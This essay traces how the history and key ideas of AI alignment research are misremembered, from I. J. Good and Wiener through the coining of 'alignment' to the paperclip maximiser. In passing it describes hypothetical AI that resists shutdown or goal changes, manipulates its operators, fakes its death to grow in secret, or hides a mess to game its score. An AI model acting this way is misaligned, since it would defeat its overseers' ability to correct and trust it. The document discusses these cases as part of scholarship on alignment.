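# How public discourse misremembers the history and claims of AI alignment research

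## What alignment research is, and how to check a claim about its past

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Journalists, politicians, critics and alignment researchers often retell the field's history, and some familiar retellings differ from the original texts.

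A much-quoted sentence by the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good is an example. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In March 2026 Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, retold the idea in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2026). He quoted Good's description of the machine as "the last invention that man need ever make" and disputed that thesis. The quotation leaves out the condition in the rest of Good's sentence, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

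History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry on a reference website, ends the quotation where Frey does. The documentary maker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers almost always leave the condition out. The omission makes Good sound untroubled about control. Even with the condition included, he was not predicting disaster, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but noted that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

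### What the field does, and who works in it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. According to the paper, most current work concerns behaviour, because scientists largely don't understand what goals, if any, today's systems have. Some researchers try to state precisely what a system should do. Others work on training methods, or on ways to check whether the finished system does what its developers wanted.

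More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, and their affiliations give a fair idea of where safety research happens. They include university groups (Berkeley, Cambridge, Tsinghua), AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba), non-profits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, and government institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea. Not all of the contributors do alignment research. There is no official list of alignment researchers, which matters when someone writes that "alignment researchers believe" something.

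An AI system can be aligned without being safe. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends, and safe when it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can still fail because it lacks ability. It can also be dangerous because it is aligned, as when it faithfully writes a fraudster's emails.

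The meaning of "alignment" has also changed. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when it referred to keeping a future, far more capable AI from taking control. Many researchers now call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its user sets, so a chatbot that invents fewer facts counts as better aligned. Others judge a system by its effect on society, and consider a recommender system misaligned if it pleases its owner but polarises its audience. These aims can conflict. Someone worried about AI taking control may object to work that reduces invented facts if it makes a system more competent without adding safeguards.

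*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a safety researcher, argues that this ambiguity makes the situation look better than it is. A developer can call a chatbot aligned because it follows instructions, and a reader may conclude that the takeover problem is under control. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a headline about "misaligned AI" refers to takeover when it refers to a chatbot that flatters people.

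### The main terms

Developers rarely write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They choose how to score its behaviour, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates two problems this creates. *Outer alignment* means giving the system the right objective. Casper and Mindermann note that a chatbot rewarded for saying things users approve of can learn to pander to users' opinions. This is an outer alignment failure because the developers chose the wrong score.

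*Inner alignment* means getting the trained system to adopt the objective it was given. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a maze. During training, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door is red, so an agent that has learned to reach doors scores the same as one that has learned to reach red things, and the score doesn't reveal which objective the agent learned. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent still goes to the door, while the second goes to the red objects.

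The maze is a thought experiment, so it is a mistake to report it as a laboratory finding. The original definition is also narrower than the usual one. Hubinger and colleagues were describing a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective, and they did not claim that every neural network does this. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) drops the search requirement and counts a model as internally aligned if it maximises the objective used in training, whatever happens inside it.

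A *utility function* gives every outcome a score, which an idealised agent tries to maximise. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results to get each action's *expected utility*, then picks the action with the highest. *Misaligned by Design* uses the diagnosis of pneumonia as an example. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a doctor scores a correct decision 0, a needless treatment −1 and a missed case −10. For a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia, treatment has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and sending the patient home has 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Treatment is therefore better, as it is at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. A system trained to minimise mistakes, counting both kinds equally, would recommend treatment only above 50%. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the system would do well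 on its training score but badly on the doctor's.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two claims that critics and defenders of the field have argued over ever since. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or, in the more famous version, about making paperclips. The thesis concerns which goals are possible and doesn't predict which ones real systems will have.

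*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help achieve very different goals. An AI with a job to finish next year has a reason to still be running next year, whatever the job is. Bostrom hedged here as well, writing that "many" agents were "likely" to pursue such steps. He also disliked the term "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used, because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return helps people pursue most of their other goals by averting trouble, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

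An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a world in which everyone survives but AI systems make all the important decisions and humans can never regain control. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, for example "5% by 2100". Definitions and time limits vary, so two people who both say 5% may not agree. Many people also give very different numbers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

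### Four ways a retelling goes wrong

Suppose a researcher named Lind wrote in 2015: "If a hospital rewards its AI for emptying beds, the system might send patients home too early." Lind, the sentence and the retellings below are invented.

| Error | What happens | A retelling of Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The idea acquires a false origin | "The worry about hospital AI comes from a 2019 film." |
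| Wrong content | The author appears to have made a different claim | "Lind argued that AI cannot understand medicine." |
| Wrong holder | One person's view becomes the field's | "AI researchers fear for hospital patients." |
| Lost condition | An "if" or a "might" disappears | "Lind warned that AI will send patients home too early." |

Frey quotes Good without his "provided" condition, so Good sounds less alarmed than he was. The same error can also make a writer sound more alarmed, as Lind does without her "if".

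Some errors are also more serious than others. People who check quotations in medical journals separate major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, from minor ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* gives as a minor example "42 patients" where the original had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, and as a major one a claim about a memory disorder that the cited sources never mention. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that about 25% of quotations contained an error and about 12% a major one. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, found a lower overall rate by dividing the errors by the number of quotations checked, where earlier studies had mostly divided by the number of references. These estimates may not hold for newspaper columns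 or forum posts. But careful professionals evidently misquote each other fairly often, so a misquoted alignment paper is not in itself a sign of hostility to the field.

### Checking a claim

Checking where an idea came from starts with finding the earliest dated text that contains it. History of Information credits Good's 1965 paper with originating the concept of runaway machine intelligence, and Barrat dates the concept to talks Good gave in 1962. But the earliest text found so far is Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), which describes an "explosion" in which machines design better machines. Good thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

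The next step is to read the text itself, including the end of the sentence and the footnotes, in as good a copy as possible. One web transcription of Good's 1965 paper gives a chance of success of "about 108", followed by a typist's reminder to check the superscript. The step after that is to find out who else held the view at the time. Good provides some evidence himself. He found it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and he complained that B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man. A writer who said that computer scientists of the 1960s expected an intelligence explosion would be attributing the view to the wrong people.

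A paper's text is better evidence of what it argued than later recollections, even the author's own. In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote a short autobiographical note for an award, which Barrat later obtained. In it he quoted the opening line of his 1965 paper, about survival, and said he now suspected that the right word was "extinction". Good marked the change openly, so the note is excellent evidence of his opinion in 1998, but not of what the paper argued.

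People who look back usually give no such signal, often because they do not notice that anything has changed. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People misremember their earlier predictions as closer to the outcome than they were, according to the research summarised in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021). *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* describes a typical experiment. Someone guesses how many muscles people use for talking, perhaps 30, then learns that the answer is 72, and later tries to recall the guess. Recollections drift towards the correct answer, even when the experimenters ask people to disregard it. The evidence that motives such as self-flattery distort these memories is generally weak, according to *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*;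 knowing the outcome may disturb the old memory, or people may reconstruct their old judgement from the outcome.

These experiments concern guesses with a known answer. It is less certain that a researcher's memory of an argument from fifteen years ago shifts as much, but when memory and text conflict, the text is the safer guide. Memory is more useful for questions that can't be settled from a text, such as what an author left out of a draft.

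Some misreadings are reasonable. Bostrom's thesis describes intelligence and final goals as axes along which possible agents "can freely vary", and a reader could fairly take this to mean that designers can install whatever goal they like. A footnote rules out that reading by explaining that the combinations are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The wording is partly responsible for the mistake, which is understandable in someone who knew only the thesis but less excusable in a critic who sets out to refute the whole paper.

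Quoting a claim accurately doesn't show whether it was true. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Neural networks did become the basis of modern AI, but without radio transmitters, and accurate quotation could not have shown in advance which idea would last. Restoring Good's condition also doesn't answer Frey, because even a perfectly docile machine would face the obstacles he describes. Frey argues that new inventions will still have to pass through clinical trials, factories and regulators, and that much practical know-how exists only in people's routines.

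## Where alignment research came from

The ideas behind alignment research go back to at least 1951. Organised work on them began around 2000, and the word "alignment" caught on only after 2014. A writer who confuses these dates can get the history wrong even if each fact they cite is accurate.

### Warnings before there was a field

The computing pioneer Alan Turing raised the prospect of a machine takeover in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He thought that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The talk's date is approximate because the programme was named after its first year but ran for several. In this passage Turing made a forecast and did not discuss how to give the machines better aims.

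Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came much closer to the modern problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that learned to play draughts by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat their programmers. Wiener worried that such machines act faster than people can follow. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants.

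Wiener warned that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that nobody can step in before it finishes, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His warning did not depend on superintelligence, because a machine could outperform people at a task, and do damage, without being smarter than they were.

Good's paper imagining an ultraintelligent machine came out in 1965, in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, though some later writers give 1966. He returned to the subject in 1970 in a less famous paper, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Some people had suggested switching a dangerous machine off. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them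 with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

An early text can resemble later work without having caused it, so these men were not necessarily the founders of alignment research. Much early alignment writing appeared on the internet forum LessWrong. A post there, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, records its author's surprise at how far Wiener overlapped with the forum's themes, which suggests that the author had not already thought of Wiener as a predecessor. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, quotes Wiener's warning in an essay for OpenMind as a statement of the problem he works on. Wiener's influence on Russell is therefore easier to document than his influence on the forum.

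### From "Friendly AI" to Bostrom's book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. According to its website, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem.

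That account is a little too simple. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By June 2001 Yudkowsky had also written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical study on the design of a benevolent machine, so the founders were writing about safety within a year of starting the institute. Yudkowsky's view of how hard safety would be is probably what changed. The institute still wanted to build an AI after it turned to "Friendly AI", since "create" stayed in the mission statement until 2007.

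The early literature was small. In a 2012 paper on the design of ethical AI, Hibbard listed the recent work in one sentence. He cited nine items since 2001 and described much of the work as "closely reasoned but not mathematical". One of the nine was Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and seek extra computing power, an example of what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Omohundro described these as tendencies that would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. People can easily omit that qualification when they cite the paper for the claim that AI systems "will" seek power.

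Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wide public, but he did not originate most of them. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life. Some of those ideas came from the extropians, a group of technological optimists whose mailing list began in 1991. Muehlhauser says the list hosted hundreds of discussions that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

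Russell belongs to a different line. In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he pointed out that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" The third edition, in 2009, discussed friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, so the two lines were connected before Bostrom's book appeared.

### Who proposed the word

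In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited responses. Lanier (2014) objected that talk of machines taking over adds "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field. Four days later, MIRI complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom. In his response, *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) urged AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He also said that "the value alignment problem" would need solving even for relatively unintelligent systems.

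One online bibliography lists Russell's comment with an AI-generated abstract, according to which experts widely agree that fears of malevolent superintelligence are exaggerated. Russell actually complained that many contributors were answering weak arguments and ignoring the substantial ones. The abstract appears to mix his comment with other people's.

MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. In the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a MIRI staff member recalled that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The bibliography dates Russell's comment to 14 November, but that is the date of Lanier's talk, and Russell must have written later. The public dates are too close together to show who came first.

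People's recollections don't settle who coined the term either. The same staff member recalled Russell suggesting it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. A later participant in the thread asked Russell at an event and reported that he said he hadn't coined it. Both accounts could be right, since Russell could have suggested a term that someone else coined.

The word "alignment" had already been available for twelve years. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, borrowed from economics the principal-agent problem, in which one party must get another with different aims to act on its behalf. Their principal was a user, and their agent was a technological artefact with a limited range of perceptions and actions. They set out conditions under which the user could trust the agent, and proved that it is always possible to create them. The abstract has nothing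 about superintelligence. Another paper at a 2004 symposium discussed aligning an agent's objective with human utility so that its choices would not have unintended effects.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, counted only 18 citations of the 2002 paper and thought it merely plausible that Russell took the phrase from there. Shapiro and Schachter used "value alignment" for AI in 2002, Russell and MIRI both began using the language of alignment in late 2014, and Russell probably suggested it to MIRI.

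MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase because its staff did not want people to think that getting a machine to learn values was the whole problem. The LessWrong participant then traces how the shorter version spread. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016 and later renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, opened under that name in July 2018. Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

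Russell himself moved on to other terms, such as "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". This helps explain why a commenter on Language Log (2025) credited the word to Yudkowsky "or at least someone in his circles". The commenter is probably wrong about who coined it but largely right about who spread it.

### Machine learning takes up the problem

Until about 2016, most alignment writing concerned idealised agents. In June of that year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated part of the subject as problems that machine-learning researchers could test experimentally. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was the quickest route across the room, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its score depended on seeing no mess.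 They also asked how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of effort, how to let it explore safely, and how to make it cope with conditions unlike those in training.

A year later Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Writing a formula that scores a good backflip is hard, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks better. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted the choices. If it scores one clip 2 and another 1, it predicts a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, that people will prefer the first, leaving aside an adjustment for human error. The robot trained to get high scores from the reward model and learned to do a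 backflip from about 900 comparisons.

By then, university researchers were also using the vocabulary of alignment. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) described his goal as building agents that learn behaviour "aligned with human preferences", and listed collaborators at Stanford, Brown, DeepMind and Montreal. In slides from the same month, Russell (2017) repeated that value alignment was necessary even for "subintelligent systems", and said there were strong economic incentives to achieve it.

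### ChatGPT and science fiction

Alignment research began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though people who first met the word "alignment" in 2023 might reasonably suppose that ChatGPT started the field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three research organisations that started or expanded in 2021 alone: Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a sceptical Quanta Magazine column from December 2022, reports that dozens of institutes had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem.

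Alignment research also contributed to ChatGPT. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued whatever text it received and did not reliably follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of a list of fruits with their French names that ends at "Apple". The model could continue it with "Pomme", but users needed some cleverness to set up such prompts. OpenAI then trained its models on people's comparisons of their answers, a development of the backflip method, and the result was a product that anyone could use. ChatGPT did change the field's public standing. According to MIRI's own history, ChatGPT's success set off a much wider discussion of extinction than before.

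There is more support for the story that alignment research came from science fiction. Both Turing and Wiener referred to Samuel Butler, whose satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines machines displacing people. Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about laws that sound safe but have unintended results. Muehlhauser's timeline lists novels beside technical papers, and some of the ideas appeared in fiction first. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of human life. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program fakes its own death in order to grow in secret, decades before Bostrom called such behaviour the "treacherous turn".

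However, the researchers mostly reached their conclusions in other ways. Wiener reasoned from programs that played draughts. Good had been studying artificial neural networks, and IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron, according to Barrat. Later writers rejected the best-known film plot outright. A Singularity Institute paper dismisses the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their masters, as fiction. It says the danger comes from machines that are indifferent to people and need the same resources. Russell makes a similar distinction in his OpenMind essay, where he calls spontaneously evil machine consciousness vanishingly unlikely.

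These disclaimers deserve some caution, since researchers who wanted academic respect had a motive to distance themselves from novels. Good, by contrast, ended the famous passage of his 1965 paper by remarking that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

### The marketing charge

Some critics regard alignment as a story that AI companies tell to make their products look powerful and themselves look responsible. A 2023 article in The Conversation comes close to this view, arguing that the idea of alignment casts companies as guardians who protect users from rogue AI, when they also develop systems that may do harm. It also objects that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and whose values count.

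The idea of AI alignment predates OpenAI, founded in December 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, so neither company invented it. The people who adopted the word "alignment" in 2014 worked at a university and a small charity, and the charity had already been writing about the problem for thirteen years.

There was some talk of branding, but it came from outside industry and was aimed at companies. When a LessWrong user reposted Russell's 2014 comment, another user remarked that phrasing the problem as "goal alignment" could help MIRI win support from business. The user reasoned that a company running self-modifying trading software would pay to know that the software was still pursuing profit, whatever the company thought about the fate of humanity. The user was right that companies would have uses for the idea, but nothing shows that MIRI acted on the advice, and its staff gave other reasons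 for their choice of word.

Russell also expected companies to have a commercial reason to work on alignment. In the 2015 Quanta interview, he predicted "a values industry", because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would ruin its maker's sales. Company researchers then helped write both papers that brought alignment into machine learning, and the methods made chatbots easier to sell. So companies have shaped alignment research since 2016, and they profit from some of it.

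The critics' better argument is about who benefits from the idea, regardless of who had it first. Lanier made a version of this argument in 2014, when he compared AI to a religion whose followers believe they are serving a deity while they enrich its priests. His example was machine translation, which companies presented as a freestanding intelligence although it relied on the unpaid work of millions of human translators. An honest worry can still be useful to a company as publicity. To show that a particular company promotes alignment mainly for publicity, a critic would need evidence of its motives, such as internal documents, rather than the field's chronology.

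### Effective altruism and the critical histories

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It took that name in 2011, eleven years after the Singularity Institute was founded. The charity evaluator GiveWell, one of the groups from which the movement grew, was considering the institute as an outsider in 2010. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) explained that readers had been asking about donations to the institute, and that the writer knew the issue only from two blogs and conversations with the institute's president.

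The effective altruism movement paid for a great deal of alignment research, though it did not create the field. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the movement's forum. These are large sums for an organisation of MIRI's size. Someone who entered the field in 2018 through an effective-altruist fellowship, and found themselves surrounded by effective altruists, would have good reason to think the movement had created it.

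The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a longer history in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence, including what its practitioners call safety work, and that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes responded to an earlier version of the argument by Torres, objecting that it grouped together people with opposed politics and mistook loose association for a common plan.

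Gebru and Torres have good evidence for their genealogy of one branch of the field. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, traces ideas of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's to the extropian mailing list. The genealogy fits Wiener badly and doesn't fit Shapiro and Schachter at all. Russell is an intermediate case, because he had put his own concern in writing by 1994 but later drew on Omohundro and Bostrom. An accurate genealogy can show why certain assumptions went unquestioned and why some people were involved and others were not, but it doesn't show that an argument is false.

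In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues ask the narrower question of how the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members. They examine career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another, so that moral convictions and claims to knowledge become hard to separate. Few young fields have depended so heavily on funders who already shared their main conclusion, though every young field recruits, awards prizes and has favourite journals. The study is better evidence about how safety research grew in the 2010s and 2020s than about where its ideas began.

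In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed research literature on AI safety, most of it peer-reviewed, and found a wide range of practical work on present-day systems, such as making models easier to interpret and more robust against deliberately misleading inputs. They warn that presenting the field as being about existential risk may exclude people who do such work for other reasons.

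The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community with its own forums and funders, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mainly studied journals and conferences, where much of that community's early writing never appeared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also covered AI safety as a whole, not just alignment. Neither study justifies generalizing about all AI safety researchers.

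### How the word spread, and why people disagree about it

For MIRI, alignment was more or less always about extinction. Its December 2014 research agenda used "aligned" to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals", and MIRI cared about this because a system without such goals might destroy humanity. In the same months, Russell was using the word for household robots as well as superintelligence. He and MIRI only partly agreed on what it meant. Russell meant giving machines the right objectives, while MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by any technical means, including limits on what the system could do.

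By July 2016 MIRI's usage had shifted, and a new agenda used "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", a definition that also fits much weaker systems. After GPT-3, many machine-learning researchers had a practical problem that the word described. In January 2022 OpenAI announced a model trained with human feedback under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* identifies a slip in this usage, from getting an AI to *want* to do what people want to getting it to *do* what they want.

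When OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling future superintelligent systems, it called the work "superalignment" because "alignment" no longer identified it specifically. University teaching has broadened the term further. In the Stanford lecture *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) offers students several meanings, in which a system does what its user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's interest, or what is morally right.

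In a May 2025 argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News, three users each corrected someone else's history of AI alignment. The user comp_throw7 wrote that the original problem was how to stop superintelligent AI from killing everyone, and that the use of "alignment" for ordinary engineering is "mostly a historical artifact". Another user, godelski, said this was never the core of alignment, which had always been about the gap between what people intend and what they get. That gap, godelski argued, appears in Asimov's stories and would lead to catastrophe only at sufficient scale. A third, hollerith, replied that Asimov never used the word, and that the first people to apply it to AI, 10 to 13 years earlier, were mainly concerned with extinction or something similarly terrible.

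There is evidence for all three accounts. The account from comp_throw7 fits the community that made the word popular. The problem godelski describes is the one in Wiener's bottle factory, and Russell's robot with the cat is an example of it from the period when the word caught on. The user hollerith is right about most of the people who spread the word but not about the first to use it, since Shapiro and Schachter were writing about ordinary software agents in 2002. The three users were dating different things, and godelski came close to noticing this when he answered that a change of jargon "doesn't mean what he discussed changed".

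## What the paperclip example was meant to show, and what it claims

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is so capable that it turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories, and then begins converting the rest of space. It is probably the best-known example in AI alignment. People disagree about who thought of it and what lesson the inventor had in mind, and critics have attacked several versions that differ from the original texts.

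### Two texts from 2003

The earliest dated mention of the paperclip example found so far is in a message that Yudkowsky sent to the extropians' mailing list on 11 March 2003. He was discussing what hostile AIs would be like, and expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems "stupid" to people only because they judge it with their full moral equipment. He didn't explain in the message how a machine would come to have such a goal.

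The other text, the conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, Bostrom suggests that such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". It would then start converting first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

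In today's vocabulary, Bostrom's second passage is closest to a failure of outer alignment, because the fault lies in the goal the programmers designed. But he doesn't say that anyone asked for paperclips. His next sentence describes a subtler mistake, in which the machine creates a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Readers who know only the paperclip example may not expect the paper's closing recommendation, which is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help with other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

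### Who thought of it first

Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message predates the paper's first public appearance by about four and a half months. That doesn't show that Yudkowsky had the idea first, because Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it, possibly before March, and no dated draft has been found. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

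The two men had also been arguing with each other for years. In a December 1998 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (1998) said that if something really was the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligent beings to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". The paperclip maximiser illustrates Bostrom's position, which Yudkowsky later came to share. Either man could have mentioned paperclips to the other in an unrecorded conversation, or they could have thought of them independently.

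Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed to have originated the paperclip example. "As far as I know, it's me," he told the podcaster Sam Harris, according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He added that if the idea began on the mailing list, he was the first person there to say "paperclips". He also remembered an earlier message in which he described an AI whose goal had escaped its makers' control and was best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message has surfaced publicly.

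A later search of the extropians' archive and of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, found no paperclips before March 2003. It dated SL4's first discussion of the idea to June 2004, but Yudkowsky had already mentioned "making lots of paperclips" in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message filed under February 2004. He mentioned it there alongside creating a stable Friendly AI, as a separate issue from the human side of the question under discussion. Since the search missed this message, it may have missed an earlier one too. So far, Yudkowsky has the earliest surviving mention and Bostrom has the earliest surviving explanation, but we can't tell from the dates who told whom.

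### From paperclips to squiggles

In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had meant the example to describe a complete failure of alignment, which leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". The thing that scores highest per gram on this function happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip. In this version nobody wants paperclips, and the structures the machine makes couldn't hold paper together.

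The two versions call for different precautions. Suppose a company wants an AI to cure disease and scores it on how few patients have symptoms. The AI might score best by getting rid of the patients, and a better scoring rule would fix that. But even with the right scoring rule, training could produce a system that pursues some odd pattern that merely accompanied high scores. In that case, defining health more carefully won't help.

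LessWrong's editors adopted Yudkowsky's account in stages. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a copy of the forum's wiki entry, still credits Bostrom with the first description. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that editors then replaced the paperclips with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and credited conversations between the two men in about 2003. A later edit credited only Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. By April 2023 the entry had become LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. It still quotes Bostrom's phrase about transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space", but the description no longer mentions him.

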